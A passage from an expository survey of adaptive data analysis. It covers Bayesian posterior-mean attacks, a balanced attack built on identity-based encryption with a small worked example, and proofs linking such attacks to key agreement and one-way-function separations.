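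Suppose m = 3 and the sample contains 000 with label 0, 100 with label 1, and 010 with label 0. The label could be the first bit, or it could be the parity of the first and third bits. These two rules agree on the four strings that end in 0 and disagree on the four that end in 1.

The analyst can find both surviving rules by asking, for each of several strings, what share of the population is that string with label 1. The reply is 1/8 if the sample implies the label is 1, 0 if it implies the label is 0, and 1/16 if it doesn't determine the label. For the strings 000, 100, 010 and 001, the replies are 0, 1/8, 0 and 1/16, which identify both rules.

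The analyst then picks one of the two rules and asks what share of the population obeys it. The true answer is either 1 or 1/2, with equal probability. The posterior mean is 3/4, which is wrong by 1/4 in either case. No other reply can guarantee a smaller error, because the sample doesn't contain the information needed to tell which answer is true. The mechanism's only defence is to prevent the analyst from finding this query.

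For larger m, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to n. Elder also reduces the search to one query by giving the strings values that shrink by a factor of three from one string to the next. The digits of the reply, written in base 3, then reveal all the information the mechanism has about the labels. This version is only of theoretical interest, because the reply must be exact to about 2^m digits.

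### Noise, rounding and error-correcting codes

Adding noise stops this attack. With m = n = 100, the effects of a known label and an unknown one on the reply differ by only about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Elder adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/(2√n), here 0.05, so an analyst would have to average about 10⁵⁸ replies to detect the difference. Elder proved that the noisy posterior mean answers exponentially many adaptive queries on this problem.

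The mechanism is protected because there are so many strings that each contributes almost nothing to an average. This protection is weaker when the rule is more complicated and the strings are shorter. If the label is a polynomial of degree 3 in the bits, the rule has about m³/6 coefficients, and the mechanism needs a sample size n of that order to learn it. But there are still only 2^m strings, so the analyst can repeat the query about each one 2^(2m) times and average the replies. This takes 2^(3m) queries in total, which is exponential in the cube root of n rather than in n, so the noisy posterior mean falls short of the guarantee for queries fixed in advance.

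Rounding leaves the analyst nothing to average, because repeating a query gives the same rounded reply. But if the rounding boundaries are fixed, the analyst can aim queries at them. Elder therefore lets the mechanism choose the boundaries separately for each query, at values that are unlikely under the prior. This handles linear classification, but Elder's main negative result covers this method and every other way of disguising the posterior mean.

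1. A hidden word of m bits comes from an error-correcting code, a set of words chosen to differ in many places. Here any two words differ in at least a tenth of their positions. Each data point gives one random position and the bit there.
2. Each data point also contains eight flips of every coin in a long list. The coins' biases are unknown, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
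3. To investigate a position, the analyst takes a coin it has not used before. The query's value is normally the coin's first flip. On the few data points that give the chosen position, the value depends on the hidden bit instead.

The query's average depends almost entirely on the coin and only slightly on the hidden bit. Elder chooses the values so that, compared with a sample that shows a 0, the posterior mean is higher by the equivalent of one extra head among the coin's 8n flips if the sample does not reveal the bit, and two extra heads if it shows a 1.

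The number of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8n, so the posterior mean takes one of 8n + 1 evenly spaced values. One extra head moves this whole range up by a step, which removes a value at the bottom and adds one at the top. An accurate mechanism must reply below 1/2 at the bottom and above 1/2 at the top. Each step therefore lowers the chance of a reply below 1/2 by about

1/(8n + 1),

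whatever the mechanism does with the values in between. As in the fingerprinting attack, only the two ends matter, so neither noise nor rounding can remove the signal.

For n = 100 the difference is 1/801, and detecting it takes on the order of 801² (about 640,000) queries per position, each with a new coin. In general the analyst needs about n²·log n queries for each of about n positions. It then knows which codewords still fit the sample. If exactly two remain, it asks what share of the population agrees with one of them, and the mechanism's answer is wrong by at least 1/20 with probability at least one half.

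For a given sample size, the chance that exactly two codewords remain may be as low as about 1/n. Elder raises it to a constant by putting about n independent copies of the problem into each data point, which multiplies the number of queries by another factor of n. Then any mechanism that computes its replies from the prior and the posterior mean fails, with constant probability, after O(n⁴·log n) queries. A Bayesian version of private multiplicative weights fails too.

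The theorem does not cover every mechanism, even on this problem. A mechanism can use all the data about the coins but ignore the data about the codeword until there is enough to determine the codeword completely. Elder showed that this works as well as if the analyst had fixed all its queries in advance. But Elder saw no way to turn it into a general method, because a slight dependence between the two parts of the data would make them hard to separate.

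The coins are essential to the result. Without them, the problem is pure classification, in which both sides know how the strings or positions are distributed and only the labels are unknown. Elder hoped such problems might be easier, and Huh's result confirms this for dense distributions, even for efficient mechanisms.

For a sample of 10,000 points, n² is 10⁸ and n⁴ is 10¹⁶. Elder took this gap as a sign that ordinary adaptive analysis might be easier than the earlier proofs suggested. But the n⁴ result is an upper limit for one family of mechanisms, and it doesn't show that any of them can answer more than n² queries on every prior.

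### A prior that makes adaptivity harmless

Elder (2017), in *Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis Guarantees from Subgaussianity*, found a large class of cases in which the posterior mean needs no disguise at all. Suppose that each data point falls into one of a finite number of categories, and that the unknown shares of these categories follow a *Dirichlet* prior. This is a standard prior that acts like a stock of A imaginary data points gathered before the real ones. If D₀ is the distribution of the imaginary points, the posterior mean is

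(A·q(D₀) + n·q(S))/(A + n).

Elder proved that, given the sample, the chance that this reply, the posterior mean, misses the true answer by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²) for every query. Rescaled to queries between −1 and 1, this equals Hoeffding's bound for a query fixed in advance. So 10,000 points, which support 10¹⁵ queries fixed in advance, can support the same number of adaptive queries. The mechanism could publish its posterior mean for every query at the start, because the posterior leaves little uncertainty about any of them.

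The reason is that the reply is stable: one more data point moves it by at most 1/(A + n + 1). With endless data the reply would settle on the true answer, so its present error is the sum of its future movements. These movements average zero at each step and keep shrinking, so their sum is typically no larger than about 1/√n. In linear classification, by contrast, one more point can move the reply from 3/4 to 1 or 1/2. Elder concludes that every hard problem in the public-prior game must have some instability of this kind.

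The guarantee depends on the prior being right. When A is small, the posterior mean is nearly the sample average, which a majority vote can defeat. But with A = 1 and 10,000 data points, the prior implies that values absent from the sample make up about 1/10,000 of the population on average. In the majority-vote attack on 400 coin-flip attributes, absent values make up almost all of the population. Elder's result doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues' proof that every mechanism without randomness fails after about n·log n queries, because their analyst knows a distribution D built to defeat the mechanism, while Elder's analyst knows only the prior.

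### Does computational hiding count as unequal knowledge?

Elder's first paper also discusses an early attempt by Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer to carry out the fingerprinting attack without giving the analyst an advantage. They replaced the attack's private-key encryption with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Elder judged that this "just hides the same information-asymmetric attack behind a computational barrier".

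Elder was right that the barrier is computational. A public key normally determines its secret key, but no known method can compute the secret key in reasonable time. A mechanism with unlimited time could compute it and would escape the attack. Nissim and colleagues agree that attacks built like the known ones cannot defeat such a mechanism if the analyst starts with no private knowledge.

The claim that the asymmetry is the same is harder to defend. In the private-key attacks, the analyst has the secret keys from the start, whereas in the public-key version it never has them and knows no more about D than the mechanism does. It knows the true answers to its own queries because it chose the values before encrypting them. Elder had argued that an analyst who doesn't know D cannot tell when a reply is wrong, and so cannot build up errors, but public-key encryption makes both possible.

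The disagreement therefore depends on what counts as knowledge. If a mechanism knows everything its data imply, it knows the secret keys and fails only because it cannot do the calculation. If it knows only what it can compute in reasonable time, the analyst does gain an advantage, but only during the game, by encrypting its own queries. Under either definition, the analyst starts with no more knowledge than the mechanism.

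Elder also objected that a prior over public and secret keys is exponentially long, so a mechanism with limited time cannot read it. Nissim and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the sampler's short program instead. For a mechanism with unlimited computing time, their game is equivalent to Elder's, because the program defines a prior. A mechanism with limited time can read the program, but their final attack still defeats it with about n² queries.

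Elder ignores computing time, which isolates the question of how much information a sample contains. But any mechanism that people can run has limited time, and giving it all the analyst's prior knowledge does not remove the n² limit. The remaining part of the objection is about the population, which in the public-key attack still consists of encryption keys. Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that lower bounds like theirs often rely on unnatural distributions, and they suggest looking for mechanisms that succeed on better-behaved ones.

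## How can the attack succeed when the analyst starts with no private knowledge?

In private-key encryption, anyone who can encrypt a message can also decrypt it, so the analyst in the 2014 attacks had to hold all the keys. Nissim and colleagues instead used public-key encryption, which lets the analyst encrypt messages without being able to decrypt them. Their analyst never obtains a secret key, yet defeats every efficient mechanism with about n² queries.

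### Two public programs

In the original game the analyst chose D. The balanced game gives that job to a separate program, the sampler.

1. Everyone receives the code of the sampler and of the analyst, along with the sample size, the number of queries and the length of a data point.
2. The sampler flips coins, picks D, and gives the mechanism n independent draws from it. It sends nothing to the analyst.
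3. The analyst and the mechanism play the usual game. The mechanism fails if any reply misses the true answer by more than 1/10.

The definition of a balanced adversary requires only that its two parts, the sampler and the analyst, be isolated from each other. Making their code public strengthens the impossibility result, because the sampler's code gives the mechanism and the analyst the same background knowledge about D, and the analyst's code lets the mechanism simulate the analyst's strategy in advance.

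The sampler and the analyst run public code with private coin flips. A mechanism that had the sampler's coins could reconstruct D, and one that had the analyst's coins could compute every query value before decrypting anything. The analyst can't see the sampler's coins either, so the only information it has that the mechanism lacks is its own coins, which are independent of D.

### Encryption to a numbered recipient

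Ordinary public-key encryption gives every recipient a separate public key. In 1984 Adi Shamir proposed *identity-based encryption*, in which one master public key serves everyone and the sender needs only the recipient's name or number. Such a scheme has four algorithms.

1. *Setup* takes a security parameter λ, which sets how hard the scheme is to break, and produces a master public key and a master secret key.
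2. *KeyGen* takes the master secret key and a recipient's number j, and produces that recipient's personal secret key.
3. *Encrypt* takes the master public key, a number j and a message, and produces a ciphertext.
4. *Decrypt* takes a personal secret key and a ciphertext, and recovers the message.

Decrypting with the right personal key must always return the original message. Security is defined by a game between a referee and an efficient attacker. The attacker receives the master public key and may collect the personal keys of any number of recipients. It then names a recipient whose key it does not have, along with two messages of equal length. The referee flips a coin to choose one of the messages and encrypts it to that recipient. The attacker may collect more keys, but never that recipient's, and then guesses which message the referee encrypted. The scheme is secure if every efficient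 attacker is right with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

The security condition must cover an adversary who collects keys, because all personal keys come from the same master secret key and the mechanism will hold up to n of them. Under this condition, even 10,000 recipients who pool their keys cannot read a message to anyone else.

### The attack

The sampler runs Setup once. It then runs KeyGen for every number from 1 to m, where m = 2000n, and lets D be the uniform distribution on the m triples

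(j, master public key, secret key of j).

Every data point therefore contains its own number and secret key, along with the shared master public key. The mechanism receives n of these triples, none of which contains the master secret key.

The analyst knows all this from the sampler's code, but it doesn't know the keys. It first finds the master public key, which is κ bits long, by asking for the population average of each bit. Since all m points contain the same key, each true answer is either 0 or 1. The analyst rounds each reply to the nearer of the two, and after κ queries it has the whole key.

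From then on it runs the fingerprinting attack on natural mechanisms. Each round has four steps.

1. The fingerprinting analyst picks a value c₁, …, c_m for each of the m numbers, where every value is −1, 0 or +1.
2. The analyst encrypts each cⱼ to recipient j with the master public key.
3. It sends the m ciphertexts as its query. The query's value at a data point (j, x, y) is the result of decrypting the j-th ciphertext with y.
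4. It passes the mechanism's reply to the fingerprinting analyst, which updates its scores and chooses the next values.

The analyst knows the true answer, which is the average of c₁, …, c_m, even though it couldn't decrypt its own ciphertexts. It also encrypts the zeros it assigns to accused points, whereas Steinke and Ullman's analyst sent those zeros openly. The mechanism therefore cannot tell which points outside its sample the analyst has accused.

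### Why the mechanism cannot withhold the key

The mechanism can read the master public key from any one of its data points, so it knows the exact answer to each of the first κ queries. It may also know from the analyst's code what the analyst will do with those answers. But each exact answer is 0 or 1, and an accurate reply is within 0.1 of it, so the analyst rounds the reply to the correct bit. To make the analyst record a wrong bit, or even to give a noncommittal reply of 0.5, the mechanism would have to be off by at least 0.5, and it would immediately lose the game.

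Differential privacy does not prevent this stage of the attack. It limits what the replies reveal about individual sample points, but the master public key is a fact about the whole population, which accurate answers are supposed to reveal.

The attack would still work if the mechanism were allowed to answer a small share of all queries wrongly. The analyst could encode the key with an error-correcting code, query the bits of the encoded key, and recover the key despite the wrong answers. The encoding would have to be long enough that the allowed errors could not corrupt much of it, but the total number of queries could remain of order n².

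Even after the analyst gets the master public key, it knows less about D than the mechanism does, because the mechanism has the same key and also the secret keys in its sample. But the public key only allows encryption, so it does not let the mechanism decrypt the ciphertexts it receives.

### Six points with public keys

In the six-point example, the mechanism holds points 2 and 5 and the analyst's values average 1/3. In the earlier version of the attack, the analyst knew the random signs in every key. In the balanced version, a list of six ordinary public keys can serve as the master public key.

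All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Each point has a secret exponent s and a public number 2ˢ. To encrypt a value, the analyst picks a fresh random exponent r and sends two numbers: 2ʳ, and the point's public number raised to the power r and multiplied by a code for the value. The code is 2 for +1, 1 for 0, and 12 for −1. (Here 12 acts as one half, since 2 × 12 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1.)

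| Point | Secret s | Public 2ˢ | Value | Random r | Ciphertext | Mechanism reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | +1 | 4 | 16, 4 | – |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | −1 | 6 | 18, 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | −1 | 9 | 6, 4 | – |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | +1 | 8 | 3, 13 | – |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | +1 | 3 | 8, 9 | +1 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | +1 | 10 | 12, 16 | – |

Each public number fits in five bits, so the list takes 30 bits and the analyst needs its first 30 queries to learn it. The first public number, 8, is 01000 in binary. If the mechanism adds a little noise and returns 0.03, 0.98, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the analyst can still round the answers to 01000.

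The analyst can fill in the ciphertext column without knowing any of the secret exponents. The mechanism decrypts the second ciphertext with the exponent 7. It computes 18⁷, which leaves a remainder of 6, and divides 3 by 6 to get 12, the code for −1. It gets +1 from the fifth ciphertext, so it has the same two values as in the private-key version. The other ciphertexts do not show their values openly. For instance, points 1 and 3 both have 4 as their second number, although their values are opposite.

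To read the fourth ciphertext, the mechanism would need 6⁸, the factor that masks the value. It knows 2⁹ = 6 from the public list and 2⁸ = 3 from the ciphertext, but not the exponents 9 and 8. Computing the mask from those two numbers is the *computational Diffie–Hellman problem*: given g, gᵃ and gᵇ, find gᵃᵇ. With the number 23 it is trivial, but for suitably chosen large groups no efficient method was known when the scheme's designers relied on it. (A full scheme must also hide partial information about the mask.)

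The last query is the same as before, except that the analyst now also encrypts the zeros for points 2 and 5.

### Running the sampler again

Each run of the public sampler produces new keys and therefore a different D. In the example, another run might give point 4 the secret exponent 6 instead of 9. Applying 6 to the fourth ciphertext yields 8, which isn't the code for any value. The new key can decrypt messages encrypted with the new run's public number, but the analyst never writes any.

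An efficient mechanism also cannot keep running the sampler until it produces the right master public key. Setup is public in every identity-based scheme, so if this method worked with noticeable probability, anyone could use it to break the encryption. To get more points from D, the mechanism would have to rerun only the second part of the sampler, KeyGen, with the original master secret key. Its sample does not contain that key, and the n personal keys it does contain do not let it generate others efficiently.

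A shared sampler helps with the dense distributions that Huh studies, but it doesn't help here because D is far from dense. If the reference distribution is one run of the sampler followed by one draw, each of D's triples has probability 1/m under D and a vastly smaller probability under the reference.

A mechanism with unlimited time can defeat the attack by running Setup with every possible sequence of coin flips until the output matches the master public key in its sample. The matching master secret key may differ from the original, but it works equally well because decryption must succeed for every pair of master keys that Setup can produce. The mechanism then generates all m personal keys, decrypts all m values and reports their exact average. In the six-point example, it tries at most 11 exponents for each point.

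In the private-key attack, one-time pads could stop even a mechanism with unlimited computing power. An analyst with no private knowledge can't use them, because encrypting with a pad requires knowing it.

### The theorem

Nissim and colleagues prove the following for any secure identity-based scheme that supports m = 2000n recipients.

*If the master public key and the personal keys are κ bits long, and n is at most polynomial in the security parameter, then this sampler and this analyst defeat every efficient mechanism with κ + Θ(n²) queries. The mechanism fails with probability above 3/4, minus a negligible term.*

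A data point consists of a number from 1 to m and two strings of κ bits, so there are m·2^(2κ) possible data points, each about log₂ n + 2κ + 11 bits long. D is uniform on only 2000n of them. The condition on n ensures that a mechanism whose running time is polynomial in n is also efficient by the encryption scheme's standards, so the security guarantee applies to it. The security parameter can be any fixed power of n, however small, such as n^0.1.

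The κ opening queries add little. The scheme that Nissim and colleagues use has keys whose length is of order λ·log n. With λ = 128, n = 10,000, base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, κ would be about 1,700, compared with n² = 100 million. Each data point would be about 3,400 bits long, compared with 153 bits in the private-key attack. Data points are longer when the analyst starts without secrets because each one must also carry the public key, and keys in identity-based schemes are longer.

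### What the proof adds

The core of the proof is the same as for private keys. Replacing the ciphertexts outside the sample with encryptions of 0 makes the mechanism natural while leaving its behaviour practically unchanged, so the fingerprinting theorem applies and gives the figure of 3/4. Two features of the balanced attack require extra work.

One difference from the private-key attack is that the keys are now related. In that attack, the analyst acted as the sampler and drew every key independently, so the keys in the sample revealed nothing about the others. Here all the keys come from one master secret key, and the mechanism also holds the master public key. The encryption scheme's security condition covers both changes. If replacing the ciphertexts noticeably changed the mechanism's behaviour, an attacker could use the mechanism to break the scheme. The attacker would request the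 personal keys for the sample points, give them to the mechanism, and simulate the game, replacing the ciphertexts one at a time. It would get only the ciphertext being replaced from the referee and make all the others itself with the master public key. There are at most m ciphertexts in each of about n² queries, so the number of replacements is of order n³. If each replacement changes the outcome by a negligible amount, their combined effect is also negligible.

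A weaker security condition would be enough for this argument. The attacker can choose the sample's numbers and the target recipient before it sees the master public key, so the scheme only needs to be secure against attackers who must name their target at the start.

The other feature is the opening phase, in which the mechanism might give false replies and leave the analyst with the wrong key. The proof compares the real game with an imaginary one in which the analyst always receives the correct key, whatever the mechanism replies. If all κ opening replies are accurate, the two games continue identically. If any is inaccurate, the mechanism has already failed the real game but could still pass the imaginary one by answering every later query accurately. The mechanism is therefore at least as likely to fail in the real game as in the imaginary one, so false opening replies cannot improve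 its chances.

### Why ordinary public keys need longer data points

The six-point example used ordinary public-key encryption, and the same method works for any n. The sampler makes a separate key pair for each of the m points, and the list of all m public keys acts as the master public key. The rest of the attack is unchanged.

The drawback is the length of the list, which is of order λ·m. For n = 10,000 and 128-bit public keys, the list is 2.56 billion bits, or 320 megabytes, and every data point must contain all of it. Learning the list also takes 2.56 billion queries. This is more than n² at that sample size, but the number grows only in proportion to λ·n, so if λ is a small power of n, it becomes a small part of the total for large samples.

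The opening phase works because every point in the population carries the information that the analyst wants. If each point carried only its own public key, a query about point j's key would be nonzero on just one of the m points, so its true average would be at most 1/m in size. The mechanism could then answer 0 every time and be accurate, and the analyst would learn nothing.

A theorem based on such long lists would apply only when each data point has many more bits than the sample has points. As Nissim and colleagues note, a better mechanism might still exist for shorter data points. Identity-based encryption removes this limitation because its master public key hardly grows with the number of recipients.

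### Which assumptions suffice

The first identity-based encryption schemes appeared in 2001, one by Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin and another by Clifford Cocks. Their security depended on more specialised assumptions about particular groups and about square roots in modular arithmetic. Nissim and colleagues rely on a later construction by Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg, which is secure if either the computational Diffie–Hellman problem or factoring is hard. The hardness of each is a standard assumption, but a large quantum computer could solve both problems.

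The theorem holds for any secure identity-based scheme, including lattice-based ones. These are usually based on *learning with errors*, the problem of finding a hidden list of numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Nguyen, Susilo and colleagues (2020) base a scheme on this problem in *Lattice-based IBE with Equality Test Supporting Flexible Authorization in the Standard Model*. Their scheme also lets recipients authorise comparisons between encrypted messages. The attack doesn't need this feature, and recipients control it for their own ciphertexts, so the keys in the sample would not open anyone else's. *Quantum Identity-Based Encryption from the Learning with Errors Problem* (2021) bases a quantum version of identity-based encryption on the same problem.

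Longer keys in a lattice scheme need not weaken the theorem. If the keys grew as λ³, for example, choosing λ = n^0.03 would keep them to about n^0.09 bits. The same adjustment would not make a list of ordinary public keys short enough, because the list has 2000n entries however short each one is.

Recent work has tested these assumptions. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the company found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical foundations of those systems. Plain learning with errors is an unstructured problem. Even on the structured problems, the attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which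 eventually exceeds every polynomial, so it would not be efficient in the theorem's sense. However, CIRG expects improvements to the attack.

A few days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, so it is unclear whether factoring or Diffie–Hellman is among them. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which include lattice-based systems. The theorem needs only one secure identity-based scheme, so it would still hold if the Döttling–Garg construction were broken, as long as learning with errors remained hard.

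## Is public-key cryptography necessary for such an attack?

The 2014 attacks need only one-way functions, whereas the balanced attack relies on public-key encryption, a stronger assumption. Nissim and colleagues proved that any balanced attack built like the known ones needs a public-key assumption. Their proof turns such an attack into a *key-agreement protocol*, in which two people who share no secret talk over an open line and end up with a common bit that no efficient eavesdropper can predict. Key agreement is the most basic task of public-key cryptography, and public-key encryption is impossible without it.

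### Two properties of the known attacks

Suppose the attack is run against a mechanism that reports exact sample averages. The *transcript* is the full list of queries and replies, and the analyst's *view* is the transcript plus the analyst's own coin flips. The known attacks on general efficient mechanisms share two properties.

1. An efficient algorithm can compute the true answer to the last query from the analyst's view. Its error is at most n^(−1/10), except with negligible probability.
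2. No efficient algorithm that has only the transcript can come within 1/10 of that answer with probability greater than 1/4, up to a negligible term.

In the known attacks, the analyst knows the last answer exactly because it chose the values it encrypted. The theorem also holds when the analyst knows that answer much less precisely. The permitted error is 0.4 at n = 10,000 and falls below 0.1 only when n exceeds ten billion.

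The second property holds because the transcript contains the master public key and the ciphertexts but none of the secret keys. A reader of the transcript knows less than the mechanism, which has the keys in its sample and still cannot answer. (If the analyst chooses the last query by a single coin flip, a guess is right half the time. Choosing among four widely spaced answers lowers this to a quarter, although the proof also works with one half.)

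### From an attack to a shared number

Call the two people Alice and Bob, and the eavesdropper Eve. Alice plays the sampler and the mechanism, and Bob plays the analyst.

1. Alice runs the sampler in private, which gives her a distribution D. She draws 2n points from it and divides them into a sample S and a second sample S′.
2. Bob starts the analyst's program with his own coin flips.
3. In each round Bob sends Alice the analyst's query. Alice sends back the query's exact average over S, and Bob passes it to the analyst.
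4. After the last query, Alice computes that query's average over S′ and keeps it to herself. Bob computes his own estimate of the true answer from the analyst's view, which the first property makes possible.

Alice needs the second sample because the analyst learns about S throughout the game, so the average of its last query over S may be far from the true answer. The points in S′ were not used in the conversation, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. Both numbers are therefore close to the true answer, and they differ by at most 2n^(−1/10), except with negligible probability.

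Suppose Eve had an efficient program that usually estimated Alice's number to within 1/20 from the transcript. A mechanism could report sample averages until the last query, then run Eve's program on the conversation so far and reply with its output. Alice's replies are the same as the ones this mechanism would send, so the program would work equally well in the game. For large n, Alice's number is within 1/20 of the true answer, so the mechanism's last reply would usually be within 1/10 of it. By the second property, no efficient program can do this reliably.

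In the six-point example, Alice generates all six secret exponents, and her sample consists of points 2 and 5. Bob's last query encrypts 0 to those two points and the result of a coin flip, say +1, to the other four. Alice can decrypt all six ciphertexts, so she gets the exact average, 2/3. Bob can compute the same average because he flipped the coin and knows the result. Eve has the public numbers and the ciphertexts, but she would have to break the encryption to learn the result.

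Here the protocol indirectly sends an encrypted coin flip from Bob to Alice, which is unsurprising because the attack already contains public-key encryption. But the same steps work for any balanced attack with the two properties, including one that doesn't explicitly use encryption.

The attack must be balanced because Alice and Bob run its two halves separately. The private-key attacks of 2014 also have both properties, but their analyst needs the sampler's keys. Alice would have to send those keys over the public channel, where Eve would read them too.

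### From close numbers to a secret bit

Alice and Bob now each have a number. The numbers are close but not equal, and Eve may know something about them, such as their sign. Nissim and colleagues extract a common bit by rounding. For example, suppose the numbers never differ by more than 0.0005 and Eve cannot reliably estimate Alice's to within 0.05.

1. Alice and Bob place marks from −1 to 1 at intervals of 0.005, the geometric mean of the two distances, and number them from 0 to 400.
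2. Alice announces a random shift between 0 and 0.005. Each of them adds it to their own number and rounds to the nearest mark.
3. Alice announces a random mask of nine bits. Each of them writes the number of their mark in binary, looks only at the positions where the mask has a 1, and outputs 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

If Alice has 0.6663, Bob has 0.6667 and the shift is 0.0021, both round to mark 334, which is 101001110 in binary. The mask 110001010 picks out the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, so both output 1.

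The random shift makes it unlikely that a rounding boundary falls between Alice's number and Bob's. A boundary separates them in at most 0.0005/0.005, or 10%, of runs, and in the general proof this share shrinks as a power of n.

The mask prevents Eve from using her partial knowledge to predict the output bit reliably. Suppose she could predict it 90% of the time. Then in at least 58% of runs, she would be right for more than 76% of the possible masks. In those runs, she could find any bit of the mark's number by comparing her predictions for a random mask and the same mask with that position flipped. The two correct outputs differ exactly when the bit is 1, and both predictions are right more than 52% of the time, so a majority vote over many masks reveals the bit. Repeating this for all nine positions would give her the mark, and with it Alice's number to within 0.0025. The second property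 rules this out. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin introduced a stronger form of this argument in 1989.

The resulting bit is only weakly secret, because Eve might still guess it almost 90% of the time. Thomas Holenstein proved in 2006 that such a protocol can be turned into a fully secure one, in which Alice and Bob almost always agree and Eve's guesses are at most negligibly better than chance.

*On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) uses a close variant of the step from approximate to exact agreement for a different statistical task. Two parties each hold a list of n signs and want to estimate the inner product of the lists, which measures how often their signs match, while a computational form of differential privacy protects the entries. Any protocol that does this with non-trivial accuracy also yields key agreement, so public-key cryptography arises in statistical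 problems other than adaptive data analysis.

### Mechanisms with unlimited computing time

*Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (Impagliazzo and Rudich, 1990) gives a short proof that key agreement between Alice and Bob cannot be secure against an eavesdropper, Eve, with unlimited time. Given the conversation Eve overheard, Alice's private computation is a random draw from those that fit it. Eve makes a second draw with the same probabilities. Bob's private coins affect Alice only through the conversation, so Eve's key matches Bob's exactly as often as Alice's does. Eve needs unlimited time only to find a computation that fits, and if P = NP, she can do this efficiently.

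A mechanism with unlimited time can use the same argument to answer the last query q. It draws a second distribution D′ at random from those the sampler might have produced, given the transcript, and replies with q(D′). The analyst's estimate is within n^(−1/10) of q(D). Since D and D′ have the same distribution given the transcript, the estimate is also within n^(−1/10) of q(D′), except with negligible probability. So q(D) and q(D′) differ by at most 2n^(−1/10), and the reply is accurate for large n.

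It follows, as Nissim and colleagues conclude, that no balanced attack with this structure can defeat every mechanism that has unlimited computing time. An analyst who chooses D can defeat all such mechanisms with one-time pads if data points are long enough, so the two versions of the game may differ in this respect.

This is grounds for optimism, but it does not provide a mechanism that wins, because the resampled reply corrects only the answer to the last query. Some of the sample averages reported earlier may already have been wrong. Nissim and colleagues leave open whether any mechanism can answer exponentially many queries from a balanced opponent when data points are too long for private multiplicative weights.

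### Why one-way functions are probably not enough

One-way functions are enough to build private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators. Nobody has built secure key agreement from them, and Impagliazzo and Rudich explained why the usual methods fail.

They considered a world in which everyone can call a black box that computes a random permutation. The permutation is one-way in the strongest sense, because the box computes it only forwards. They proved that if P = NP, Eve can break every key-agreement protocol in this world. A protocol that used a one-way permutation only by calling it would work there too, so proving such a protocol secure in this world would also prove that P ≠ NP. They also constructed a world in which one-way permutations exist but key agreement does not, so no proof that one-way permutations imply key agreement can hold in every world with a black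 box.

The separation applies to balanced attacks because the protocol above only runs the sampler and the analyst as programs. If someone used a one-way function as a black box to build an attack with the two properties, Alice and Bob could turn that attack into the kind of key agreement that Impagliazzo and Rudich ruled out.

A random function allows a weak form of key agreement, which Ralph Merkle proposed in 1974. *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) describes a simple version. Alice and Bob each pick 10t random numbers between 1 and t², apply the function to them and publish the results. They almost certainly have a number in common, which they recognise from the matching results and use as their key. Eve, the eavesdropper, has to search for that number. If t is one million, Alice and Bob each make ten million calls to the function, while Eve needs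 about 500 billion.

Barak and Mahmoody proved that no protocol based only on a random function can beat this quadratic gap by more than a constant factor. The 1990 paper's attack needed about t⁶ calls against parties who make t. Combined with the reduction, the newer bound implies that if the sampler and the analyst make t calls between them, a mechanism with otherwise unlimited computation can work out the last answer using on the order of t² calls. The public-key attack, by contrast, defeats mechanisms with any polynomial running time.

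This evidence is strong but is not a proof. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one cryptographic construction that their argument does not cover, an identification scheme whose users prove statements about the code of the one-way function instead of just calling it. The Döttling–Garg encryption scheme, which Nissim and colleagues use in their attack, also works with the code of its underlying operations, and so gets around earlier black-box impossibility results. A similar idea might produce key agreement from one-way functions.

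### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers only attacks with both properties, and a balanced attack might lack either one. Elder's attack on the posterior mean lacks the first, because its analyst asks the last query without knowing which of two candidates is true. Resampling D does not help against such a query, because the second draw may well pick the wrong candidate. However, Elder's attack defeats only a certain family of mechanisms.

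A small change to the analyst can also remove the second property. An analyst who knows the true answers could ask only trivial queries after detecting a wrong reply. It would still defeat every mechanism that the original analyst defeats, since one error is enough. But a mechanism that reports exact sample averages can give a wrong reply before the last query, and the last query would then be easy. The theorem as stated would not cover this analyst, although the attack would depend on public-key encryption as much as before.

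If one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not, a situation Russell Impagliazzo named *Minicrypt* in 1995, there are therefore two possibilities. Someone may find a different kind of balanced attack that needs only one-way functions, or an efficient mechanism may be able to answer many more than n² queries from every balanced adversary.

The theorem gives little help in building such a mechanism. If key agreement is impossible, then for each attack in which the analyst knows the last answer, some efficient program can extract that answer from the transcript noticeably more than a quarter of the time, at least for infinitely many sample sizes. But the program may differ from one attack to the next, while a single mechanism must handle every attack and answer every query.

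Neither possibility appears to have been settled since 2023. Lyu and Talwar, and Cohen and colleagues, proved new limits, but these apply to analysts who know the secrets hidden in D. Cohen and colleagues still cite the 2023 theorem as the hardness result for the balanced game. Huh has made progress on mechanisms by restricting D, which allows more than n² queries without any cryptographic assumption.

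No one has proved that secure public-key cryptography exists. Barak and Mahmoody warned that its standard constructions rely on algebraic problems whose structure might allow unforeseen attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in December 2026 and, because of them, moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. But the replacements are also public-key systems, based on different mathematics.

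## When does shared knowledge let an efficient mechanism answer far more?

In the encrypted attacks, the population is a tiny set of points scattered among a vast number of possible ones, and the mechanism cannot generate more of them. The attacks also need an analyst who remembers every reply and uses it as well as possible. If any of these features is missing, an efficient mechanism can often answer many more than n² queries, sometimes without adding noise.

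### Populations with few distinct points

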